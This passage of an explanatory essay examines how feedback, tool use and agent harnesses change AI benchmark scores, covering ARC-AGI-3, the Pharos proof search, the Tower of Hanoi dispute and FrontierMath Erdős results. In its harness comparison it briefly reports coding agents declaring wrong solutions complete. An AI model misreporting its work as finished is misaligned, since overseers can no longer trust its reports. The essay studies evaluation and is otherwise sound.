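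The model might also not have known what the judge wanted. Huang and colleagues found a clear case of this in an earlier experiment that asked for a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt didn't clearly say that the text had to include all of them, but the feedback did. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, the first answers were better than the earlier experiment's revised ones. Some RefineBench items may also reveal part of the answer, since language models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers before the benchmark's researchers edited them.

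Models given only half of a checklist dealt with the items they had seen but still struggled with the others. The feedback apparently didn't make them better at finding faults on their own.

### Accurate feedback that models fail to use

If correct revisions came entirely from the feedback, a model with a good enough tutor would get everything right. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4.1 mini as the tutor. The tutor had the right answer and, for some tests, a full solution. After each wrong answer, it explained the mistake, and software hid the final answer if the explanation contained it. The model being tested had up to ten tries.

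Better feedback helped a lot. Llama 4 Maverick solved 14 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 when it was told only that its answers were wrong, and 22 when it was given the tutor's explanations. But no model reached its target score, which is the score it would have achieved by using all the feedback it received, allowing for faulty explanations. On AIME, even the best models ended 15 to 25 percent short of their targets.

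Jiang and colleagues then had another model, o4-mini, classify the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never solved on four of the tests. Depending on the test, between 63 and 100 percent were classified as cases where the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude failed to use it. Two people checked a sample of these classifications and agreed with 96 percent.

Some of these failures were simple repetition. GPQA has four options per question, so crossing off the rejected ones would have given Maverick 100 percent by the fourth try. It scored about 86 percent after up to ten tries, despite being told after each one whether it was right. On other multiple-choice tests, models often kept returning to the same one or two options even after learning they were wrong. Tao and colleagues saw this too. After being told an answer was incorrect, Llama-3.1-405B found the right one 17 percent of the time,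 when guessing among the other three options would have succeeded 33 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did better than guessing, at 41 percent.

When Jiang and colleagues excluded answers that a model had already tried, scores rose but still fell short of the target. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Failing after ten accurate explanations is stronger evidence of a limit than failing one unaided attempt, but the limit may be in the model's ability to use feedback rather than its ability to solve the problem.

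*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) found the same weakness in GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models, which made limited use of a teacher's comments over several turns. The teacher revealed the solution in only 0.3 percent of cases.

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and separated the effect of feedback from the effect of extra tries by comparing five independent attempts with five attempts in which the model received feedback after each failure. On 28 tasks that required specialised reasoning, no model solved more than about 14 percent with independent attempts, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50 percent with feedback. Some of that gain may have come from the evaluators' knowledge, because the paper found that critics who could see the grading criteria generally helped models fix many more faults than critics who could not.

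Feedback also changed how far apart the models scored, and scores without feedback would have predicted these changes poorly. On HumanEval Pro, a set of programming tasks, the best and worst models were 11 points apart with independent attempts and 52 points apart when they could see details of the failed tests. On AdvancedIF, a test of following complicated instructions, feedback shrank the gap from 33 points to 7.

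### Would the feedback exist in use?

One view is that a test without feedback is unnatural. Programmers run their code and read the error messages, and mathematicians show drafts to colleagues. People also ask AI systems for revisions. Lee and colleagues report that about 10 percent of roughly 159,000 requests in a collection of real ChatGPT conversations were for some kind of refinement. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) adds that getting the information it needs is itself one of a model's abilities, and that most earlier benchmarks can hardly measure it.

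A simulation by Yen and colleagues gives this view some practical support. In it, a developer tries four models on ten HumanEval Pro tasks, picks the best and then uses it with feedback on new tasks. When the developer judged the models on five independent attempts, the chosen model solved 71 percent of the new tasks on average. Judging them on three attempts with feedback raised this to 97 percent and cost less.

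The opposing view is that part of the improvement comes from the evaluator's answer key. Huang and colleagues ask, "If we already know the answer, why do we need to do this?" Feedback from an answer key is no use to someone working on an unsolved problem. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) makes the related point that improving with outside feedback doesn't show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

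Each view is right about some kinds of feedback, which can usefully be divided by whether they would be available where people use the system. Lean's result on a formal proof would be, since anyone can run the checker. So would the criticism inside a harness such as ProofCouncil, because its critics are language models that have never seen the answer. Feedback based on a mathematics competition's answer key would not be available for a new problem.

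Software tests can help reveal a model's ability or supply what it lacks. Programmers often have some tests, but an experiment may give the model more than a programmer would have. *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (2026) describes feedback based on a benchmark's public tests and half of its private ones. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the public tests alone would have warned a user about roughly 60 percent of the wrong programs. Adding these private tests raised that share to over 90 percent.

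Expert criticism is harder to classify. A mathematician can often see that a lemma is false without knowing how to prove the theorem, so experts can give this feedback even on an open problem. But it takes the expert's time, and the resulting proof shows what the model and the expert can do together. A checklist drawn from a finished solution, however, is available only after somebody has solved the problem.

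Feedback can reveal what a model is able to do even if users would never have that feedback. Suppose a model writes a correct program of several hundred lines after being told only that its first two attempts were wrong. Those two verdicts can't have supplied the program, so the model is able to write it. But a user with no way to check the code might have accepted the first attempt.

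## When tools or a harness raise the score, what has the model shown?

Some parts of a harness only remove obstacles that have little to do with the task. But a harness can also do part of the task, and then the score overstates what the model can do.

### What each part of a harness does

On its own, a language model only continues text. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes the loop that turns it into an agent. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a search query or code. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the context, the text the model can see, and the model continues from there.

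Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, had models reconstruct a hidden formula one term at a time. At each step, the model received the correct terms so far and enough data to work out the next one. Without tools, accuracy collapsed as the formula grew, and small models collapsed sooner than leading ones. When they could write and run code, even small models avoided the collapse. The models wrote the programs themselves, so they could evidently find a method that worked. They couldn't reliably carry out the calculation in their own text, and the computer took over that part. The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle raises the same issue. Web search can contribute much more than running code does, as when GPT-5.4 Pro found a preprint that let it skip much of a FrontierMath problem.

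A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. On longer tasks, a harness can save the model's findings to a file or have the model summarise its work before the window fills up. These notes contain only what the model wrote. If a person adds notes on how to solve the task, those notes are outside help, even if the harness keeps them in the same file.

Some harnesses only keep a list of the model's plans, while others include advice. Liu describes Rethlas, a mathematics harness that instructs the model to build simple examples, look for counterexamples and work out what failed attempts have in common. This is real help from mathematicians, but a student would get the same advice for almost any problem.

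**Sub-agents** are extra copies of the model, or other models, each with its own context. Each can concentrate on one part of the problem without reading everything the others have tried. They also provide more attempts, so some of the benefit may be the same as from plain retries. Dividing up the task is part of solving the problem, and the model has done that part only if it chose the division itself rather than following one that a programmer built into the harness.

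When a fresh copy of a model checks the model's work, as in ProofCouncil, the model has shown that it can find the errors the copy catches. A compiler, or a scorer trained on people's judgments, adds information from outside the model.

A harness can supply a stopping rule. In a chat window, the model stops after each reply until the user responds. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can keep the model working until it reaches a stated goal. The rule contains no part of the solution, but a system that stops too early won't reach it.

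Liu expects better models to make some of these parts unnecessary, especially detailed instructions that compensate for a model's weaknesses. A task longer than the context window will still need some kind of harness.

### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from ARC Prize, a non-profit. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with the median for people who completed the same level. These medians come from tests with about 500 members of the public. People can solve all of the games. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1 percent when the benchmark launched in March 2026.

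The harness caused many of the later failures. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness kept the model's past moves and some brief notes but discarded its private reasoning after every action. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest parts.

OpenAI kept the reasoning from one move to the next and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises older text. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness.

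ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that a model's developer designed for it, including preserved reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results for both, at six settings for how much the model reasons:

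| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small differences within the last column mean little. The gap between the columns is too large and consistent to be luck. Runs with the adapter also cost less at every setting. At maximum effort, the run cost about $17,000 instead of $26,000.

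Preserved reasoning probably isn't the whole explanation. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, but the adapter still raised the score by 61 points. Much of that gain presumably came from better handling of the conversation history.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100 percent, but only with the adapter. On the Standard harness it scored 70.3 percent, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026).

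ARC Prize keeps both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, including how well they decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with that harness. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer intended it to have.

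The adapter contains no information about the games, so the Astra models' scores with it are good evidence that they can work the games out. The Standard score is evidence of a real but different weakness: the models often fail when their notes are the only record they can keep of their reasoning. The people in the human tests didn't face that difficulty, since they could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier.

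ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run code. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program for navigation, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

### How much does the harness usually matter?

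Changing the harness often has little effect on the success rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on the same 50 command-line tasks. Each combination had one attempt per task and up to 15 minutes.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus solved | MiniMax M2.5 solved | Qwen tokens per solved task | MiniMax tokens per solved task |
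|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

The largest difference in success rates, 8 points, comes from only four tasks, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 18 points. Token counts differ about 40-fold, but some of that may come from how the harnesses count. Goose's total for Qwen averages about 750 tokens per turn, which seems very low for an agent that has to reread its instructions and history every turn. Vats and Golev themselves list accounting differences as a possible cause.

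The harness also affected how the agents failed. With Goose, the agent often stopped without claiming to have finished, while with OpenHands-SDK it more often declared a wrong solution complete or ran out of turns. This pattern was similar for both models, so an evaluator who saw only one harness could easily mistake the harness's effects for the model's own behavior.

Larger experiments have also found that the choice of harness has small effects on coding tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32 percent of the variation in success, compared with 2.7 percent for models and 0.3 percent for harnesses. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared a simple harness with three alternatives, using four models. None of the alternatives clearly raised any model's single-attempt score, and five of the 12 comparisons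 showed a clear drop.

METR, formerly ARC Evals (no relation to ARC Prize), found something similar in 2024 when it compared two ways of improving GPT-4 on 195 agent tasks. OpenAI's further training of the base model had raised the success rate by 26 points, from about 5 to 30 percent. METR's better prompts, extra tools and system for choosing between possible actions added another 8 points, but that gain was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise a model's abilities dramatically once the developer has trained it well to act as an agent.

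ARC-AGI-3 is one large exception, and *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports another. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, changing the harness moved the accuracy of one of Anthropic's Opus models by up to 28 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but on the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured harness.

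The results are probably mixed because most coding harnesses already provide the essentials: a command line, a record of past actions and enough time for several steps. Swapping one for another therefore changes little. The effect is large when a harness lacks something the task requires, such as memory in ARC-AGI-3. Similarly, one of the open-source harnesses performed very poorly until METR added proper handling of long outputs and of commands that ran for too long.

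Harnesses with similar average scores can also differ greatly on particular tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a case study of the benchmark CORE-Bench, for each task, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded with at least one harness, and so did GPT-5.4. Part of this combined 100 percent score may be luck, as with the imaginary selector in *The Capability Frontier*, but none of the individual failures were on tasks the models could not do.

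The harness can also change how a model solves a task. With Claude Code, Opus 4.6 took 41 percent of its answers from the original program's text output and 3 percent from reading a figure. With another harness, CORE-Agent, it took 21 percent from text output and 31 percent from reading a figure.

### Pharos and the proof that a chat window didn't find

Mathematicians Bin Guo and Song-Yan Xie wanted a new proof of the Miyaoka–Mori criterion, a 1980s theorem that gives a condition under which rational curves, a particularly simple kind of curve, pass through every point of a given curve. The classical proof goes through number systems that work like arithmetic modulo a prime. Guo, Xie and their colleague Du tried GPT-6 Astra Pro in its web interface, but it did not find the proof they wanted even after many rounds of mathematical guidance, according to Liu.

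Pharos, a harness for research mathematics, took 19 hours and 57 minutes to find a proof without the detour. All of its agents ran on GPT-6 Astra. *Constructing Rational Curves via Jets on Projective Varieties with Non-Nef Canonical Bundle* (Guo and Xie, 2026) presents the proof, and an appendix by the Pharos team describes the run.

A main agent divided the work among seven workers and tracked which approaches were making progress. When a worker submitted a proof of a potentially useful result, a separate verifier checked it, and accepted results went into a shared collection. The verifier rejected 97 of 382 submissions. Pharos began with seven broad approaches, mostly from the existing literature, but none produced a complete proof. The successful idea emerged later in the run. The final proof used four of the 273 results in the collection, and the last two arrived in the final 11 minutes.

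After about 19 hours, Guo and Xie read a progress report, recognised approaches they had already found to be dead ends, and suggested stopping the run. But the Pharos team's rule was to continue as long as the system reported a promising direction. With a 19-hour limit, the run would have counted as a failure.

The two mathematicians had meant to warn Pharos about those dead ends, but the files were left out by accident. When the team repeated the run with the experts' suggestions included, Pharos reached essentially the same proof in 11 hours and 38 minutes. None of the suggested directions became part of the proof, but quickly refuting them helped the system identify the gap it still had to close.

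The chat failures therefore did not show that GPT-6 Astra could not find the proof. The mathematical idea came from the model, since Pharos supplied a way to organise research and no expert intervened in the first run. The experts' guidance may have hurt in the chat sessions, because their earlier conversations with AI systems had led to several failed approaches.

It is less clear which part of Pharos made the difference. The run processed about 2.5 billion tokens, nearly all of which the agents read rather than wrote. That is presumably far more than the chat sessions used, although it used less than two weeks' allowance on a $200 ChatGPT subscription. Nobody reports giving GPT-6 Astra the same budget in a simple loop. The result also covers only one problem, which Liu, a Pharos contributor, presents among selected successes.

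An earlier case compares a simple harness with an elaborate one, both running mainly on GPT-5.5. Rethlas, the simple one, has one agent that writes proofs and another that checks them. It failed all three attempts at a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of independence. Danus, the predecessor of Pharos, solved the problem in about five days with seven workers. It proved 3,157 intermediate results and used 499 of them to prove the main theorem. Danus also consulted GPT-5.5 Pro 13 times, but that model had made no progress on the problem by itself. As with Pharos, the elaborate system had much more computing power, so its better organisation may not fully explain its success.

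### Who gets the credit?

OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 as a sign that the AGI era had begun. The Next Web objected in the headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The objection is right that readers should see the scores with and without the harness, but it gives the harness too much credit. The model still had to solve the games, while the harness kept track of what it had worked out.

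One side of the dispute wants to score the model alone. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize originally barred custom harnesses to measure the model's general intelligence, not the human intelligence used to build a system for the task. A common interface also makes comparisons between companies fairer. But every agent benchmark needs some harness. Discarding a model's reasoning after every move is also a design choice, and it may hurt some models more than others.

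OpenAI would instead test models with the settings it uses in its own products. This is closer to what users get, and it avoids failures caused by missing features. But a comparison between two companies' models then also compares their memory systems.

Vats and Golev argue for scoring each combination of model and harness, along with its cost. This is the most useful option for someone choosing a coding agent, who doesn't need to know how much each part contributed, but it is less useful for predicting what the model will do in a different harness. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), evaluators who want to judge a model should test it in several harnesses, while those who want to judge a product can treat the harness as part of it.

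One rule of thumb is that a general harness draws out the model's ability, while one built for the task adds ability of its own. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, makes a similar distinction. Noqta reports that he would allow general-purpose settings available to all users but prohibit harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark".

A test with Duke University supports the rule. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on one ARC-AGI-3 game with a harness people had designed for it, but zero on an unfamiliar game. Much of the high score evidently came from strategies that people had built into the harness, and those strategies didn't transfer.

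Strands Agents reports that its general-purpose harness raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30.16 to 99.95 percent. If that result holds up, it fits the rule. But outside teams normally have access only to the public games, while the official scores come from ARC Prize's semi-private games, so the two figures may not be comparable.

The rule works less well for some other harnesses. Web search is a very general tool, but it can supply the whole answer. METR's most advanced harness for GPT-4 was also general, but it used a model trained on 8,947 human ratings to choose between possible actions, so some of its judgment came from people. Pharos is an exception in the other direction, because its developers built it specifically for research mathematics but didn't build in anything about rational curves.

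A harness can also be "built for the task" by the model itself. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system in which the model stores memories, writes reusable skills, creates sub-agents and revises its own prompt as it plays. By the end of a game, the model may have made the harness highly specialised.

Asking who supplied the task-specific knowledge is therefore more informative. By that test, the Provider Adapter, Pharos and Continual Harness mainly reveal what the model can do, while the Duke harness and a search that finds the solution supply part of the answer.

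Some systems remain hard to classify. Tufa Labs won a mid-year ARC-AGI-3 prize with The Duck, in which a small open model plays by writing and running Python. ARC Prize explains that the harness treats each game as an interactive coding problem. People supplied that useful insight, but the model still has to work out the rules of each game. Tufa Labs later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 percent, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the Standard harness, though the competition used a different set of games and required entries to run offline. The winning entry's model is unlikely to be better than Astra at understanding new games, so much of the credit probably belongs to what Tufa Labs built around it.

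## Which failures survive more generous testing?

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles without letting them run code. The researchers could make each puzzle larger without changing its rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of $n$ pieces swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

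The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, and most models could write up to 64,000 tokens. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to zero as the size grew. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five disks but began to fail at around eight. The models still failed at the largest sizes when a puzzle counted as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. Near the size where accuracy reached zero, they also wrote less reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt included the full solution method, they still failed at about the same size.

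Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Some commentators went further. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, called the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "truly remote" if they could not solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that first-semester AI students solve routinely, though it noted that many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

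### Output limits, impossible puzzles and code

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, attributed the failures to the tests. Each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so a solution for 13 disks needs about 82,000, more than the 64,000 allowed. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the grading software counted those puzzles as failures. When Lawsen asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, their accuracy was very high, though there were only a few trials.

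The objection that some River Crossing puzzles were impossible is correct. Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles in a revised version of their paper, along with the Tower of Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks. They point out that models still failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

The token limit explains much less. As Lawsen concedes, most models failed with fewer than nine disks, where the full answer would easily have fit within the limit. Lawsen suggests that they chose to cut their answers short, and one model did write that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". But according to Shojaee and colleagues, with eight disks the first wrong move came around move 40 of 255. With ten, it usually came within the first 100 moves of 1,023. A model that understood the solution and only wanted to save space would not make a wrong move that early.

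The success with code is harder to interpret. The program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so a model may have memorized it. Shojaee and colleagues compare allowing code to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. That comparison is reasonable if the test is meant to measure how well a model carries out steps, but then a failure shows that the model can't carry out many steps without code, which is a much narrower conclusion than that it faces a barrier to reasoning.

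Small errors might also add up. A model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time will complete 255 moves without a mistake only about 8 percent of the time. Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule this out by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness. It did slightly worse, failing at eight disks, where it had solved 18 percent of the puzzles with normal sampling. So random sampling errors weren't the main cause, but the model may still have consistently chosen the wrong move in a small share of positions.

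### Eight disks, then twenty

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given only solvable versions of River Crossing, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

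The Tower of Hanoi results held up better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, and the model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that token limits were not the main constraint, since none of the models' answers reached the limit.

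A few months later, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks. Their system, MAKER, made the required 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. It used a relatively small model with no special training in reasoning. In each call, the model received only the current position and produced one move. MAKER repeated the call, counting each answer as a vote, until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers with signs of trouble, such as bad formatting.

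If the model picks the right move with probability $p$, and all its errors are the same wrong move, the vote picks the right one with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With a lead of three votes, the system makes a mistake about once in a million moves when $p = 0.99$ and about once in a billion when $p = 0.999$.

MAKER's success shows that models could nearly always work out the next move, even in puzzles far larger than the ones they had failed to solve. They had failed because they could not keep choosing the right move over a long sequence without something to catch their errors. People had designed the division into single moves, though, so the result doesn't show that a model could have organised the work itself.

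Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that in Checkers Jumping it sometimes isn't. OpenAI's o4-mini got most steps right almost every time, but it got a few wrong more than half the time, and extra votes didn't correct those errors. With voting on single steps, its success rate dropped from 76 percent with 11 pieces a side to 16 percent with 12.

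Pushkin and Abbé then changed the procedure for steps on which the votes disagreed. The model had to write out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and the system took its votes from those longer sequences. Looking ahead gave the model a chance to detect bad moves from their consequences. The success rate rose to 56 percent with 12 pieces a side and was 76 percent with 13. GPT-5.2 reached 80 percent with 17. The models used no code or other tools, although the prompt contained the solution strategy. Better elicitation can therefore remove even an error that a model makes repeatedly.

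AI models are still weak at long calculations. Koplow and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, two leading models from 2026, on their hidden-formula task. With 127 terms known and no tools, each model found the next term in only three of 100 attempts. Random guessing would succeed about once in 220. When the models could run code, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all 50 attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 in 49 of 50.

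A further experiment with two smaller models confirms that the difficulty is in carrying out the calculation. After a model had solved one step with a program, Koplow and colleagues switched off code execution, left the working program in view and asked for the next step. Accuracy fell to about chance, and three rounds of revision didn't help.

The finding in *The Illusion of Thinking* that survives is that models struggle with long, exact calculations when they have to do every step themselves in one answer. We can infer little from this about tasks where they can run code or check their work along the way.

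### Counting letters

Counting is an even simpler test of whether a model can keep track of something. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan gave more than 100 model variants a row of identical letters ("a, a, a, a") and asked how many there were. They lengthened the row until the model could no longer answer reliably. Every model reached that point far below the amount of text it could accept.

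A model would count correctly up to its limit, then suddenly start giving round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when the true count was nowhere near them. Reasoning versions of models often used several times as many tokens as the ordinary versions, but their limits were only slightly higher and sometimes lower.

Dai and Fan also examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google that made its first mistake at 27 letters. They could read the count from this activity up to that point, but beyond it the signal broke down along with the answers. This is better evidence of a limit than wrong answers alone, because it makes it less likely that the model had the right count but failed to report it.

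Dai and Fan's conclusion that language models lack open-ended logical ability is too strong. Changing the letter or the punctuation between letters changed how far several models could count, so the measured limits partly depend on the prompt. The models also had to answer without tools. A one-line program can count letters perfectly if the harness saves the text in a file, although a model that had to retype 1,000 letters into the program might lose its place. Dai and Fan ran their tests before GPT-6 Astra came out and found that newer models could often count further, so today's best models probably have higher limits.

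### Stopping the search too early

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep looking once they have found a fairly good answer. In the first task, the model picked numbers between 0 and 10 and learned the height of a hidden curve at each one. The curve had many moderate peaks and one very high, narrow peak, and the model's score was the highest point it found. In the second, the model explored a tree in which some branches offered good rewards early but hardly improved after that. The third was a logic puzzle in which one hidden condition counted for much more than the others.

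A search program of a few lines did better than every model on all three tasks. Models tended to settle on an early find and spend their remaining queries near it. More queries didn't reliably fix this. On the hidden curve, GPT-5 scored 0.85 with 36 queries and 0.72 with 48, while the program scored 0.94 with 36 and 0.97 with 48. On the tree, GPT-5 improved from 0.58 with 36 queries to 0.77 with 60, still below the program's 0.94 with 36.

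GPT-5 ran without its reasoning mode in these tests, so its scores don't show the best it could do. But reasoning might not have helped, since it made the smaller GPT-5 mini worse on both the curve and the tree. The simple programs also had an advantage, because the researchers who wrote them knew where the traps were. The program for the hidden curve used 80 percent of its queries on points spread across the whole range, which is a good way to find a narrow peak.

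Part of the failure was an elicitation gap, because simple changes to the set-up raised the same models' scores. JafariRaviz and colleagues split the queries among several independent runs and kept the best result. They prove that on these tasks, splitting cannot beat the best possible single run, so the models must have been using their single runs badly. Scores rose further when the model periodically summarised what it had found and continued from the summary.

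The study's newest models were from the GPT-5 family. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come with no instructions, suggest that the latest models can explore much better, at least when the harness preserves their reasoning.

### Open problems with a proof checker

A person with a computer could do most of these puzzles quickly, but nobody had solved any of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős when the benchmark began. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, picked the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting out of 652 that were still open.

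Each agent gets only one attempt per problem, but it can test its drafts in Lean until it runs out of its 72 hours or $300, so a failure is much stronger evidence of inability than a failure on a direct query. The benchmark also mostly avoids Apple's mistake of setting impossible tasks in River Crossing, because an agent can succeed by disproving a false conjecture. A task could be impossible only if Lean's axioms can neither prove nor disprove the conjecture.

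GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems. It disproved problem 74, about infinite graphs, for $218, and proved problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, for $247. The other four models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI) resolved none.

Astra also disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". This counts as a failure in the official score because it cost $405. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom set the spending limit using the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. They later discarded any result that cost more than $300 at the real prices. The limit they set also makes Astra's other failures slightly more informative, because it let those attempts use between $545 and $572 each.

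Adamczewski and Bloom then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different versions of the agent. Including the benchmark run, it resolved five of the problems at least once:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

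Astra never solved problems 1, 548 or 571 for $300 or less, so the official budget was probably too small for these three. It solved problem 74 every time, so that problem was easy for it by comparison.

Astra attempted another 56 problems two to five times each, 172 attempts in total, and solved none of them. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

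Three failures on one problem rule out only success rates above 63 percent, but we can learn more from the results as a whole. Astra's record on problems 548 and 571 might suggest that it has a one in three chance per attempt on problems like these. At that rate, three attempts would solve a problem about 70 percent of the time, so having solved two, Astra has probably missed only about one more through bad luck. It could have missed many more problems on which its chance is just a few percent, because three attempts would usually fail on those.

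The failures are therefore good evidence that Astra could not reliably solve most of these problems and prove the results in Lean for several hundred dollars each. Every failed attempt in the benchmark run had used up its budget, so some might have succeeded with more money, and the failures do not show a plateau like the ones in the AISI budget curves. Human mathematicians had not solved the problems either, so the failures don't identify anything that people can do but AI cannot.

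### When a newer model succeeds

GPT-5.6 Sol failed its only attempt at problem 74, which Astra has solved six times, once for just $47. Astra's success shows that the problem has a solution and that an agent can reach it in this harness, but not that Sol could have solved it too. Sol may have been unable to find the argument, or it may have had a one in ten chance and been unlucky. Finding out would require running Sol on problem 74 again, with more attempts, more money or a better harness. Adamczewski and Bloom report extra attempts only with Astra.

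A similar mistake is possible in the Apple dispute. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the three-pair version of River Crossing, an 11-move puzzle that most of the models Apple tested had failed. Gemini may simply have been better at the puzzle than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its success does not show that Apple tested Claude unfairly on it.

This mistake is easy to make because AI improves so quickly. A critic says that AI systems can't do some task, a new model does it a few months later, and people conclude that the critic underestimated the old model. The critic may have been right about the old model and wrong only about its successors. In the AISI experiment, older models failed many tasks that newer ones solved, even though both had the same large budgets.

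Evidence of an elicitation failure has to come from the same model under better conditions. Pushkin and Abbé provide this for o4-mini, and Koplow and colleagues provide it for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8. OpenAI also provided it by changing the ARC-AGI-3 harness, which nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games. Lawsen's test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weaker evidence because it changed the task from listing moves to writing a program.

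If the old model fails again, the evidence for a real limit is stronger, but how much stronger depends on how well the new conditions suit the task. Sometimes nobody can run the test because the developer has withdrawn the model.

### Limits of a model, its training or its architecture

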